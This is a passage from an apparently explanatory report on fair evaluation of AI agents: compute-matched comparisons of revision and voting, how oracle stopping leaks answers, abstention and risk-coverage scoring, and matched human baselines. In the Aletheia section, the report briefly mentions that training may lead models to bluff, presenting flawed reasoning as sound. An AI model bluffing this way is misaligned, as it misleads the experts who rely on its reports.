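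| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | 30 of 150 |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% | 55 of 150 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | 17 of 150 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% | 48 of 150 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | 8 of 150 |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% | 24 of 150 |

Majority voting beat the model's own choice in all six settings, and the difference was significant in the four with smaller models. The gap narrowed at 7B mainly because the model's choice matched the majority more often. When they disagreed and exactly one was right, the 7B model was right in 20% of cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH-500. It would have to be right in more than half of these cases to beat the vote. These rates are rough because there were so few disagreements, and a much larger model might well pass 50%. The prompt may also have been too simple, since the smallest model picked the first attempt about three quarters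 of the time.

Mirzaei's first analysis made two errors in this comparison. The scoring script graded the majority answer instead of the model's choice, which made best-of-eight look about as good as equal-budget sampling. A server limit also rejected 151 requests, mostly those with long solutions to hard problems. For the smallest model, this left only 78 of the 150 MATH-500 questions with results from every method, and the single attempt scored 67.9% on those 78 but 47.3% on all 150. Evaluators can catch both kinds of error by recalculating each arm's score separately and checking that every arm has a result for every task.

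### A loop that never ran

The smallest model in Mirzaei's results approved all its first answers, so Reflexion, which looks like one of the better methods for that model, was only a single attempt that used little compute. The 3B model approved its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH-500 questions, so the same code tested a different procedure on each model and benchmark.

Forcing the loop to run changed the smallest model's results from 3.9 points above the baseline to 5.0 below it on GSM8K, and from 1.7 above to 9.0 below on MATH-500. Any study of an agent that decides when to revise should therefore report how often it revised and how many rounds it used. The forced version is a separate arm that tests whether revising helps, while the original tests the product as a user would run it.

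### Two studies in which revision gained

Two papers from the student workshop at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) report results more favourable to revision or debate.

Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, compared majority voting, debate and mixture-of-agents using Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects. In debate, agents revise their answers after reading each other's. In mixture-of-agents, several copies of the model answer, further copies read all the answers and write improved ones, and a final call merges the results. A single attempt scored 64.3%, and the best scores were 68.7% for majority voting, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for mixture-of-agents.

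The methods used roughly comparable amounts of computing. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated computing time from the number of calculations and the amount of data moved through memory, and allowed each method up to about 20 times the estimate for a single attempt. The vote's score levelled off at around ten attempts, so a larger budget probably wouldn't have closed the gap. But each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, and the researchers give no interval for the differences of 1.3 and 2.7 points. They also tried many more settings for debate and mixture-of-agents than for voting, so those two methods had more chances of a lucky best score. Luck is a weaker explanation for the mixture-of-agents result, because that method was more efficient than voting across many settings.

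In the same experiment, a single model scored lower when it revised its own answer than when it answered once. This agrees with Mirzaei's results for Self-Refine. The methods that improved scores gave the model several answers to compare, so the gain may come from combining different attempts rather than from self-criticism. The larger model may also explain why debate did better here than in Mirzaei's study.

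In the other workshop paper, Simhadri tested agents with tools, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one arm, the agent reviewed a finished run once and could rewrite the answer, but it could not make new tool calls and had no information from the reference answer. In another, the agent had up to seven tries and stopped as soon as its answer matched the reference. The table gives accuracy, with average tokens per task in brackets.

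| Method | HotPotQA | FEVER | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 38.3% (9,200) | 62.2% (3,500) | 75.7% (3,700) |
| One blind revision | 39.2% (12,400) | 63.7% (6,000) | 85.9% (4,800) |
| Vote over three runs | 44.4% (27,800) | 63.3% (10,800) | 79.2% (11,400) |
| Retries with oracle stopping | 46.0% (46,600) | 78.4% (18,700) | 84.7% (5,700) |

Simhadri reported each method's token use but didn't equalise it. Even so, the GSM8K result favours blind revision, which scored 6.7 points higher than the vote with less than half the tokens. On FEVER, where the agent checks factual claims, blind revision scored about the same as the vote with roughly half the tokens. On HotPotQA, where many failures came from searches that didn't find the facts, revising without new searches gained less than a point.

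The GSM8K baseline looks weak, though. Mirzaei's 7B model solved about 90% of its GSM8K sample with one attempt and no tools, while Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 76% of Simhadri's. The retry arm left 15% unsolved, even though it allowed up to seven tries and used the reference answer to determine when to stop. Some failures may therefore have come from the harness, perhaps from the format it required for actions and answers, and the revision step may have fixed those. A better single run could have left far fewer errors for revision to correct.

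### How oracle stopping leaks the answer

The retry arm's gains of 7.7 points on HotPotQA and 16.2 on FEVER depend on the reference answer. Even if the agent never sees that answer, stopping when the grader marks an attempt correct uses information that a user wouldn't have.

Suppose 60% of first drafts are right, and each revision corrects 20% of wrong answers and spoils 10% of right ones. After three revisions, 64.4% of the answers are right. If the grader stops the loop at the first right answer, no right answer is spoiled, and the score rises to 79.5%. The agent revises equally well in both cases, so the 15-point difference comes entirely from the grader stopping the loop.

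An agent asked to try again also learns that its last answer was wrong. FEVER has only three possible labels (supported, refuted and not enough information), so an agent with up to seven tries could find the right one by elimination. The fair baseline for such a loop is a series of fresh attempts that also stops when the grader accepts one. Simhadri instead compared the loop with a vote over three runs, which had no help from the grader. Even with this advantage, the loop beat the vote on HotPotQA by only 1.6 points, which is within the variation between repeats of the experiment, and it used two thirds more tokens.

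### The UK AI Security Institute's two feedback conditions

In June 2026, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, a team led by the UK AI Security Institute, published a much larger test of oracle feedback, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They tested three models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, all released between May 2025 and March 2026. The five main benchmarks were Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions, excluding multiple-choice), SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs), TerminalBench (command-line tasks), HealthBench (medical conversations) and FrontierMath (advanced mathematics).

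Every model used the same simple harness, which summarised the earlier history when it grew too long. The agents could submit up to 999 answers in one run. A run ended early if a second model judged that three submissions in a row were equivalent. Each model made five runs per task in each of two conditions:

- Without feedback, the harness replied "Your answer has been saved" to every submission.
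- With oracle feedback, the harness reported truthfully whether the answer was correct and ended the run if it was. On HealthBench it reported the number of points scored.

After each submission that didn't end the run, the same prompt invited the agent in both conditions to refine its answer or try a different approach. The agent in the condition without feedback therefore received uninformative feedback rather than none, so the comparison isolates the value of a truthful verdict, including its effect on when to stop.

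The table first shows how much the average score rose when the budget grew from the top of the usual published range to the study's cap. The last two columns show the iteration gain, which is how much higher the score is when any submission counts than when only the first does. Gains are in percentage points, except HealthBench's budget gain, which uses that benchmark's own scale.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Token cap per run | Gain from the larger budget | Iteration gain, no feedback | Iteration gain, oracle feedback |
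|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 5 million | 11.9 | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 30 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| TerminalBench | 86 | 10 million | 1.3 | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 10 million | 0.3 | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| FrontierMath | 12 | 10 million | 11.7 | 5.3 | 7.5 |

The larger budgets mattered most on Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, where the usual budgets were 64,000 and 1 million tokens. On the two software benchmarks, published evaluations already allowed several million tokens, and raising the cap further changed little. In results the study reused from 71 cybersecurity challenges, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models generally reached higher scores at the large budgets. A comparison at one small budget can therefore miss much of what an arm could do.

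McFadyen and colleagues estimate that oracle feedback multiplied the odds of eventual success by about 2.2 on Humanity's Last Exam and 1.3 on SWE-Bench Pro, and both effects were statistically significant. They found no significant effect on the other three benchmarks. FrontierMath had only 12 tasks, so they could have missed a useful effect there. On TerminalBench, the estimated effect was close to zero and more precise, even though the iteration gain was 4 points higher with feedback. Part of that gap probably comes from chance differences in the first submissions, which the agents made before getting any feedback.

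On Humanity's Last Exam, feedback seems to have helped by telling agents when an answer was wrong, which gave them a reason to keep searching. Without it, 98% of runs ended because the agent kept submitting the same answer. The gain from feedback also built up more slowly than on SWE-Bench Pro, taking 12 or 13 submissions rather than three or four to reach 90% of its final size.

The gains of 25.2 and 9.3 points were measured under equal caps, but the two conditions may not have used the same amount of the budget. Oracle runs ended at the first correct answer, and most runs without feedback ended when the answers became repetitive.

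### A perfect selector in the no-feedback arm

In the study's main curves, a run counts as successful once it has submitted any correct answer, and a HealthBench run gets its best score so far. This rule suits the oracle condition, because the run ends on the correct answer and the user would know which one it was. Without feedback, the user would have a list of submissions and no way to tell which was right, so the scoring in effect gives the no-feedback arm a perfect selector.

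The rule also hides cases where an agent submits a right answer and then changes it to a wrong one. These runs still count as successes, so the curve can never fall.

McFadyen and colleagues checked the effect by scoring the runs without feedback on only their first or last submission. Solve rates fell on most benchmarks, with the largest drop on HealthBench, where the models often reached a good answer and then abandoned it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models tended to keep a correct answer once they had found it. A small pilot suggested that a language model choosing among the submissions could recover much of the loss on some benchmarks.

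The arm without feedback already relied on the grader to pick its best submission, so the lack of a significant feedback effect on three benchmarks doesn't mean that feedback would be useless to a real agent there. If that arm had to submit its last answer, the advantage of oracle feedback would probably be larger, especially on HealthBench. An evaluator can avoid the problem by using the same rule to choose the final answer in every arm, such as taking the last submission or the one the verifier scores highest.

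### What kind of ceiling an oracle sets

Oracle feedback shows roughly how much an agent could gain from verdicts that are never wrong. A real verifier sometimes accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones, so its verdicts should help less on average. If an agent scores 50% with uninformative feedback, 56% with the fixed verifier's verdicts and 70% with oracle verdicts, the verifier's verdicts add 6 of the possible 20 points. A small oracle gain suggests that a more accurate verifier won't help much, while a large gain shows only that there is room for improvement.

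The ceiling applies only to verdicts, though, and a verifier can report more than that. A failed test may show which line of code crashed, which could help more than an accurate verdict of "incorrect". If the fixed verifier gives explanations, the matching oracle arm should give truthful explanations too, because otherwise the fixed verifier could beat its supposed ceiling.

### Long runs and fresh starts in coding

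McFadyen and colleagues also split the same total token budget equally among one, two, five or ten independent runs, and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. Ten short runs overtook the single long run only at a total of 23 to 30 million tokens on SWE-Bench Pro and 5 to 10 million on TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, the short runs took the lead at about 219,000 tokens.

Dong and Shigida found the opposite for programming contests, where independent calls beat an agent at every spending level. A contest problem fits in one prompt, but a software repair requires the agent to explore an unfamiliar codebase before it can answer, and a tenth of the budget may run out before it finishes. The long run's advantage may therefore come from having enough budget to complete one attempt, rather than from revising it.

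Even when the short runs led at the full cap, they gained only 2.8 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 6.3 on TerminalBench. They may also have spent more in total, because many long runs stopped early after repeating an answer. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 did worse on TerminalBench with ten runs than with one. The analysis pooled runs with and without oracle feedback, so it doesn't measure blind refinement alone.

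The 12.7-point gain from iterating without feedback on SWE-Bench Pro also lacks a matched baseline, because it is measured against the agent's own first submission. To show that revising code beats starting again, a study would need to compare revision with fresh attempts, each long enough to finish, using the same total spending and the same rule for choosing the final answer.

### A matched feedback experiment still to be run

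The October 2026 version of *DeFAb* describes a planned experiment that isolates feedback more closely. The tasks come from the Gene Ontology, a database of what genes do. Each task presents a small theory and an observation that contradicts one of the theory's predictions. The model has to add an exception that covers the right cases without changing the other predictions.

Two arms each get one proposal and one revision, but only one arm receives the verifier's findings. Both arms use the same evidence, prompt style, limits on calls and output, and rule for selecting the final answer. A third arm makes a single proposal and serves only as a reference point that uses less compute. The plan covers an untrained model with 7 billion parameters and three versions trained on verified revisions.

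*DeFAb* requires a positive result to have a 97.5% confidence interval entirely above zero, and a practically important gain to be at least five percentage points. The plan includes reporting the tasks that each arm wins and loses, the predictions that revisions damage, and the actual tokens and time used. Reporting tokens matters here because the feedback is extra text to read.

The tasks for this experiment are still under development, so there are no results yet. The design can show what the verifier's report adds to a revision, but not whether revising beats starting again, because there is no arm in which the agent makes two fresh proposals. There is also no arm in which the agent gets an uninformative message, so part of any gain could come from getting a reply at all rather than from the report's content.

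## Abstention: comparing arms that answer different numbers of tasks

In the arms described so far, the agent submits an answer to every task, even if its verifier has rejected everything it wrote. Many real agents can decline to answer, so two arms may answer different numbers of tasks. The choice of denominator can then make either arm look better.

### How an agent ends up without an answer

An agent may leave a task unanswered for several reasons. A verifier may reject every draft until the agent reaches its limit on attempts, time or money. An answer's confidence score may fall below a threshold. The model may also report that it can't solve the task, or the software may fail.

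An agent that stops without an approved answer can still submit one. *ProofCouncil* (Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues, 2026) describes a mathematics agent that stops when its critic accepts a proof or when it reaches a limit on rounds, cost or time. The agent was entered in a test of ten research problems with unpublished solutions, reported in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026). The rules required a solution to every problem. On one problem the critic rejected every version, but the agent submitted a proof anyway, and expert referees judged it correct apart from minor revisions. If the agent had abstained whenever its critic objected, it would have lost that answer.

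Technical failures can look like abstentions. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) ran a proof-writing agent on an open problem in coding theory and required three models to approve a proof unanimously. In 10 of 12 checks, one model returned an error or a response that the software couldn't read, and the software recorded this as a rejection. No proof could have passed those checks, yet the results looked the same as real unanimous rejections. Evaluators should therefore log a reason for every missing answer and separate technical failures from the verifier's rejections.

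Evaluators also need a rule for whether to count tasks on which an arm submits nothing. The agent ProofCouncil submitted nothing for one of ten problems because of repeated timeouts at the model's provider. Schmitt and colleagues left that problem out and reported that the agent solved six of the other nine, while a single query to GPT-5.5 Pro solved four. The agent cost about $350 per problem and the single query about $12. The single query answered the tenth problem on a separate retry, so if that answer was correct, the gap over all ten problems would be six to five. Provider timeouts are little evidence of an agent's mathematical ability, but an agent that makes many calls has more chances to hit one, so a user would want to know how often this happens.

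### The risk-coverage curve

An arm's overall accuracy (the share of all tasks it gets right) is its coverage (the share of tasks it answers) multiplied by its conditional accuracy (the share of those answers that are right). Its risk is the share of its answers that are wrong, or one minus conditional accuracy. Conditional accuracy and risk are undefined for an arm that never answers, because calculating them would mean dividing by zero.

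The risk-coverage curve shows how risk changes as an arm answers more tasks. To draw it, evaluators have the arm answer every task and give each answer a confidence score. They sort the answers by confidence, keep the top 10%, 20% and so on, and calculate the risk at each step. Risk is lower at low coverage if the score is informative, and the curve is roughly flat if the score is no better than random. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the underlying idea to a 1970 paper by Chow, who worked out when a classifier should reject a case, given the penalties for errors and rejections.

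Users can compare risk at a fixed coverage or coverage at a fixed risk. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares two confidence scores for the model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. At 80% coverage, the risk was 36.9% with a score based on the average log-likelihood of the answer, and 27.1% with a score based on the model's check of its own answer. With risk limited to 10%, the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the first score and 46.3% using the second.

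### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose arm A answers all 100 tasks and gets 60 right, while arm B answers 60 of them and gets 50 right. B has higher conditional accuracy (83% against 60%) but produces ten fewer right answers.

We can combine these results into one score by giving one point for each right answer, zero for each missing answer, and subtracting w points for each wrong answer. A then scores 60 − 40w and B scores 50 − 10w, so B scores higher only if w is more than 1/3.

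But this comparison lets B decline tasks, while A has to answer every task. Suppose A drops its 40 least confident answers and 52 of the remaining 60 are right. The table includes this version of A and one that drops 40 answers at random.

| Arm | Answered | Right | Wrong | Conditional accuracy | Score, w = 0 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, answering everything | 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 60 | 20 | −60 |
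| B | 60 | 50 | 10 | 83% | 50 | 40 | 20 |
| A, keeping its 60 most confident answers | 60 | 52 | 8 | 87% | 52 | 44 | 28 |
| A, keeping 60 answers at random | 60 | 36 | 24 | 60% | 36 | 12 | −36 |

B's advantage came from being allowed to abstain. When A can also decline tasks, it gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones than B, so it scores higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Making the comparison fair

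Every arm should have the same option to abstain, explained in the same words, because instructions can largely determine coverage. In the First Proof test, GPT-5.5 Pro had instructions not to return until it had a complete proof. The four systems produced 39 of a possible 40 solutions, and the missing one was due to a technical failure in ProofCouncil. Each solution, including one that the system itself had described as only partial, went to at least two expert referees.

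Giving models the option to abstain may not be enough, because they often fail to use it. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one version and decline the other. The best model handled both versions correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Evaluators should therefore also collect a confidence score for every answer, so they can apply an abstention threshold themselves.

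Evaluators can compare the arms at equal coverage. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy and another that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. The second might also reach 99% on the 5% of questions where its confidence is highest, so these figures don't show which model is better at declining questions it would get wrong. If one arm's coverage is fixed, evaluators can adjust the other arm's confidence threshold to match it. Some confidence scores require the model to answer the same question several times, and those extra answers count toward the budget.

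The penalty for a wrong answer should be fixed before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, the evaluators in the 100-task example could make either arm win by choosing a value of w above or below 1/3. The agent needs to know the penalty too, because the best time to guess depends on it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes putting a confidence target in the instructions. If the agent should answer only when its chance of being right is above q, the matching penalty is:

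w = q / (1 − q)

A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, and a target of 90% gives 9. (For 75% the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) The break-even penalty of 1/3 in the example corresponds to a target of 25%. This is also the accuracy of A's additional answers, since A answers 40 more tasks than B but gets only ten more right.

With no penalty for wrong answers, guessing can't lower the score, so an agent has no reason to decline. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examined give no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth may give partial credit. If the penalty is very high, an arm that never answers can win. This would happen at a penalty of 9, where all the arms in the table score below zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) shows that an arm scores above zero only if its conditional accuracy is higher than the confidence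 target. A penalty of 9 corresponds to a target of 90%, and the best conditional accuracy in the table is 87%.

Finally, a study should include a random-abstention control, which withholds answers at random until its coverage matches that of the arm being tested. In the example, this cuts A's wrong answers from 40 to 24 without any judgement about which answers are wrong. At a penalty of 3, it also raises A's score from −60 to −36. If a team reports only fewer wrong answers or a better penalised score, its method may be no better than withholding answers at random. Evaluators can calculate the control's expected result from A's overall accuracy, without any new runs.

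### Answering better and declining better

Even at equal coverage, an arm can have fewer wrong answers for two different reasons. It may solve more of the tasks, or it may be better at withholding its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues separate the two by comparing each answer with what the starting model would have said:

wrong answers left = wrong answers at the start − net corrections − wrong answers withheld

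Net corrections are the wrong answers that become right, minus the right answers that become wrong. Suppose that B uses the same model as A, and that A had been wrong on 24 of the 40 tasks that B declined. Those 24 account for most of the fall from 40 wrong answers to 10, and the remaining 6 are net corrections. When A drops its least confident answers, it withholds 32 wrong ones and corrects none. Random abstention would withhold 16. A's confidence score finds mistakes better than B's abstention does, although B is more accurate than A on the tasks it answers.

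Zhang and colleagues used this method to test whether training a model to abstain works better than applying a threshold to a model without that training. The threshold used semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it is asked the same question repeatedly. They tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on three sets of factual questions. The table shows the average risk at equal coverage.

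| Abstention training method | Risk after training | Risk of the untrained model with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% |

The threshold did better than two of the three methods. TruthRL, the third, beat the threshold because it answered more questions correctly. It was no better at declining. The starting model would have been wrong on about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined, and the figure for the threshold was almost the same. When Zhang and colleagues trained the models only for accuracy and then added a threshold based on the models' internal activity, the risk at TruthRL's coverage was 26.0%.

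Equal coverage may require adjusting the threshold arm, because TruthRL's coverage was hard to control in the study. Changing the reward for abstaining during training moved coverage by less than 5 points in eight of nine settings, and not always in the intended direction. These results come from small models answering factual questions, so they may not apply to agents that work on long tasks.

### Correct results per hour of expert checking

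Without an automatic grader, as with most new proofs, an expert has to check each answer before anyone can use it. A natural measure is then the number of correct results per hour of expert checking. If every check in the 100-task example takes an hour, A produces 0.60 correct results per hour and B produces 0.83.

Wrong answers can take longer to check, because the expert may have to search for a subtle flaw. If a right answer takes one hour to check and a wrong one takes three, A's rate falls to 0.33 and B's to 0.63. Evaluators should therefore record the hours spent checking each kind of answer.

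This is the right measure when there are more tasks than the experts have time to check. With 60 hours, one hour per check and a long list of similar tasks, B would yield about 50 correct results and A about 36. But if there are only 100 tasks, and the experts have 100 hours and no other use for them, A yields 60 and B yields 50. The measure is also a poor guide for someone who needs one particular problem solved, since an agent that declines that problem is no help.

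An arm can achieve a very high rate by answering only the easiest task, so a study should also report the total number of correct results. Another safeguard is to limit how many right answers the verifier may throw away. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, recommend rejecting as many wrong answers as possible within such a limit. Their measure of the experts' workload is the number of answers they have to check for each right one that reaches them:

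answers checked per right one = 1 + (1 − p)f / (pt)

As before, p is the share of candidates that are right, and t and f are the verifier's true-positive and false-positive rates. The number of answers experts check for each right one is one divided by the verifier's precision. With p = 0.05, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, this number is 3.1. Halving f lowers it to 2.1, while raising t to 1 lowers it only to 2.9.

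Nie and colleagues tested a verifier that first lists possible errors and then checks each one separately. They compared it with a vote among repeated verdicts by the same model, allowing each method to reject at most 5% of valid solutions. On competition problems, the vote accepted 62% of invalid solutions and the new verifier accepted 30%. On research-level problems, the vote accepted 64% and the new verifier 42%. They chose the thresholds using the test solutions, so someone who sets a threshold in advance may reject more than 5% of valid solutions.

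### Aletheia and Deep Think

Aletheia, the Google DeepMind agent from the Erdős study, is a useful case because it often declines to answer. Its generator, verifier and reviser all use the same Gemini base model. The generator drafts a solution in ordinary mathematical prose, and the verifier gives one of three verdicts, described in *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026). If the solution is judged correct, it goes to the user. If it needs minor fixes, the reviser edits it and returns it to the verifier. If it is critically flawed, the generator starts again. Aletheia gives no answer if it reaches its limit on attempts without an approved solution.

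Feng and colleagues separated the verifier from the generator because they found that the model could then recognise flaws it had missed while writing. They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

They compared Aletheia with Gemini Deep Think, which explores many ideas in parallel and can use more or less computing on each problem. They ran Deep Think once per problem at each level of computing, without tools, and human experts graded the results. The table shows both systems' scores with the January 2026 base model. Figures marked "about" are approximate values from Luong and Mirrokni's charts.

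| | IMO-ProofBench Advanced | FutureMath Basic |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad | Doctoral-level exercises from an internal benchmark |
| Aletheia's coverage | 97% (29 of 30) | Under 60% |
| Aletheia's conditional accuracy | 96% | Over 82% |
| Aletheia's overall score | 93% | About 46% |
| Deep Think's best overall score | About 90% | About 38% |

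Feng and colleagues state that Aletheia's computing "cannot be precisely controlled", because the loop runs for longer on some problems than on others. They therefore plotted Aletheia as a single point beside Deep Think's curve. The plot compares the systems by the amount of computing they actually used, and Aletheia scored higher than Deep Think did with similar or larger amounts. The lack of control makes it harder to say how much computing Aletheia saved, but it doesn't explain Aletheia's higher score.

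The evidence therefore supports only a comparison of the whole agent with Deep Think at similar compute. Abstention didn't inflate Aletheia's overall scores, because unanswered problems seem to have counted as zero. Aletheia scored 96% on the 29 of 30 problems it answered, which is 93% across all 30. But its lead on the olympiad problems is only about one problem. Its lead on FutureMath Basic is larger, although Deep Think's score there was erratic, reaching 30% early and then falling before it rose to 38%. With one run per problem, some of the eight-point gap may be luck.

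The comparison doesn't separate the effects of verification, revision, fresh starts, extra computing on harder problems, and abstention. Comparing Aletheia's conditional accuracy of 82% on FutureMath Basic with Deep Think's overall score of 38% would be especially misleading, because Aletheia's figures imply that it answered only about 56% of the exercises. Even if Deep Think had also answered 56%, and a perfect selector had kept all its right answers, its conditional accuracy would have been 38/56, or 68%. So better abstention alone can't explain the gap at that coverage, and Aletheia must also have solved more of the exercises.

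To measure what abstention contributed, the experts would need to grade the drafts that Aletheia withheld. They could then compare its verifier's choices with random abstention and count the right answers the verifier rejected. Running the same frozen verifier on Deep Think's answers, with the threshold set so that both systems answered the same share of tasks, would help separate the effect of choosing better when to decline from the effect of producing better answers.

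The choice of final answer can also affect conditional accuracy, as it did on the first batch of First Proof problems in February 2026. Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia twice, with two different base models. Both runs answered the same six of the ten problems. On the other four, the agent either reported that it had found no solution or ran out of time. Most of the experts consulted judged four of the six answers correct in one run and five in the other, for conditional accuracies of 67% and 83%. The headline result of six out of six counts only the better answer to each problem, chosen after the experts had graded both, so the graders served as a perfect selector.

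Feng and colleagues value an agent's admission that it failed to solve a problem, because such admissions saved time in their work with mathematicians. They suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in return for greater accuracy, since few experts are available to check proofs. Judging by the FutureMath Basic scores, experts would read about 56 of Aletheia's answers for every 100 exercises to find 46 right ones. If Deep Think answered every exercise, they would read 100 to find 38. The saving in checking probably varies with the problems' difficulty, and most of the answers that experts read in the Erdős study were wrong.

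## The human-only arm under a matched budget

The human-only arm is needed because it can show whether people would have done the tasks just as well as the agent for the same money or in the same time, which can't be learned by comparing the agent with other ways of running a model.

Many published human baselines are too weak for this comparison. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines against a checklist they had drawn up and concluded that current methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and models reliably. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, drew on that work to write a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. Under this standard, evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited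 and motivated, what tools and how much time they had, how much time they used, and any difference between the human test and the model's.

They also point out that people can underperform for the same reasons as a badly prompted model. If people lack time, tools or a reason to try hard, their score will be too low and the model will look too strong.

### Who takes part

The participants should be the people who would otherwise do the work, because "expert" covers a wide range. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers to fix issues in the software of METR, the nonprofit evaluator where most of the researchers worked. An agent could therefore beat the contractors and lose to the maintainers on the same tasks. On its page of current measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons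 of Frontier AI Models*, METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who already knows the project.

The people in the human-only arm should not have helped to write the tasks they attempt. *APEX-Agents* (2026), a benchmark of banking, law and consulting tasks, reports that experts who had neither written nor reviewed the tasks did 96 of them from scratch. They took 1.37 hours on average, while the experts' advance estimate for those tasks was 1.70 hours, which is 24% too high. (The paper's figure of 33% seems to use the estimate for the whole benchmark.) A study that relied on the estimates would have overstated the cost of human work. The attempts also exposed minor faults in the instructions, scoring criteria or other task data for 10% of the tasks.

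McCaslin and colleagues recommend choosing the number of participants with a power calculation, which estimates how many attempts a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Small samples give imprecise estimates. If 12 of 24 independent attempts succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 30% to 70%.

A model starts with broad training on most subjects, so people may need time to catch up. *TasteVal* paid each of its experts to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review. During this time they saw only a broad summary of the problem, so they couldn't start solving it early.

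### Keeping AI out

People in this arm should have everything the agent gets, plus ordinary aids such as web search. The evaluators also have to define what counts as AI help, and they need a specific rule for search engines that show AI-written summaries.

*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, let its participants use any internet resource except AI tools. All participants had to state whether they had used AI and list their sources. Those hired through Upwork, a website for freelancers, also had to run a time tracker that captured their screens. Self-reports depend on honesty, and screen captures don't show what someone does on a phone. A supervised room or a supplied computer that blocks AI services would be stricter, but might make people work less naturally. Evaluators should decide in advance how to handle attempts that break the rule, and report how many there were.

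### Pay, time limits and unfinished attempts

*ABC-Bench* limited people to five hours per challenge and paid them on completion, with no extra pay for extra hours. This gave them no reason to exaggerate their hours, but it may have encouraged some to submit the first passable answer. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate another arrangement with an invented study that pays $200 an hour, plus a bonus that rises with the score.

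*OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) measures how long office tasks take people. An expert reviews each piece of work, and if it fails, the worker revises it and the revision time is counted. Two people do each task, and if one takes more than 1.3 times as long as the other, a third person does it too. This is a good way to measure the time needed for acceptable work, but it would be a poor match for an agent that submits once without feedback, because the workers get feedback from the expert's review.

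Studies that measure how long people take on tasks often drop the failed attempts. *Think Fast* (2026) collected 733 human attempts at problems from 12 benchmark families and used only the 495 successful ones to set the task times. In the study by Kwa and colleagues, 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, and the task times again came from the successful attempts.

Suppose ten people have four hours each for a task. Six finish in two hours, and four run out of time. The successful attempts average two hours, but the group works 28 hours in total, or 4.7 hours per solution. If the agent's costs include its failed runs, they should be compared with the 4.7 hours. When time runs out, the grader should score whatever the person has produced, and an attempt with nothing to score counts as a failure. The same applies to people who give up. Power cuts and illness can justify a fresh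 attempt, under the same rule that covers technical failures in the agent's arm.

### Equal hours, equal dollars and equal computing

People and agents use time, money and computing in very different proportions, so which one does better can depend on the unit used to match their budgets. In an invented example, an expert charges $120 an hour, works for eight hours, uses 20 GPU hours at $2.50 each, and solves 60% of tasks. One agent run takes two hours, uses ten GPU hours across several machines, costs $40 and solves 15%. The runs succeed independently of each other, and a test can identify correct answers.

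| Held equal | Agent runs per task | Solved by the agent | Solved by the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight hours of work, one run at a time | 4 | 48% | 60% |
| $1,010 | 25 | 98% | 60% |
| 20 GPU hours | 2 | 28% | 60% |

The expert wins when the agent has the same hours or computing as the expert, but the agent wins by a wide margin when it has the same amount of money. A company choosing what to pay for needs the comparison in dollars. Hours matter more to someone with a deadline, and GPU time matters more to a laboratory with plenty of researchers but too few chips.

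Matching budgets by hours can give a very different comparison from matching them by dollars. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that on tasks at the limit of their ability, where they succeed half the time, leading models cost roughly 3% as much as a person. At that price, the money for one human attempt would buy about 33 agent attempts.

### RE-Bench and what has changed since

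*RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) compared agents and people on seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a piece of GPU code run faster. The 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. People and agents had the same starting solution, the same machines and a way to check their scores as they worked. Of the expert attempts, 82% scored above zero, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

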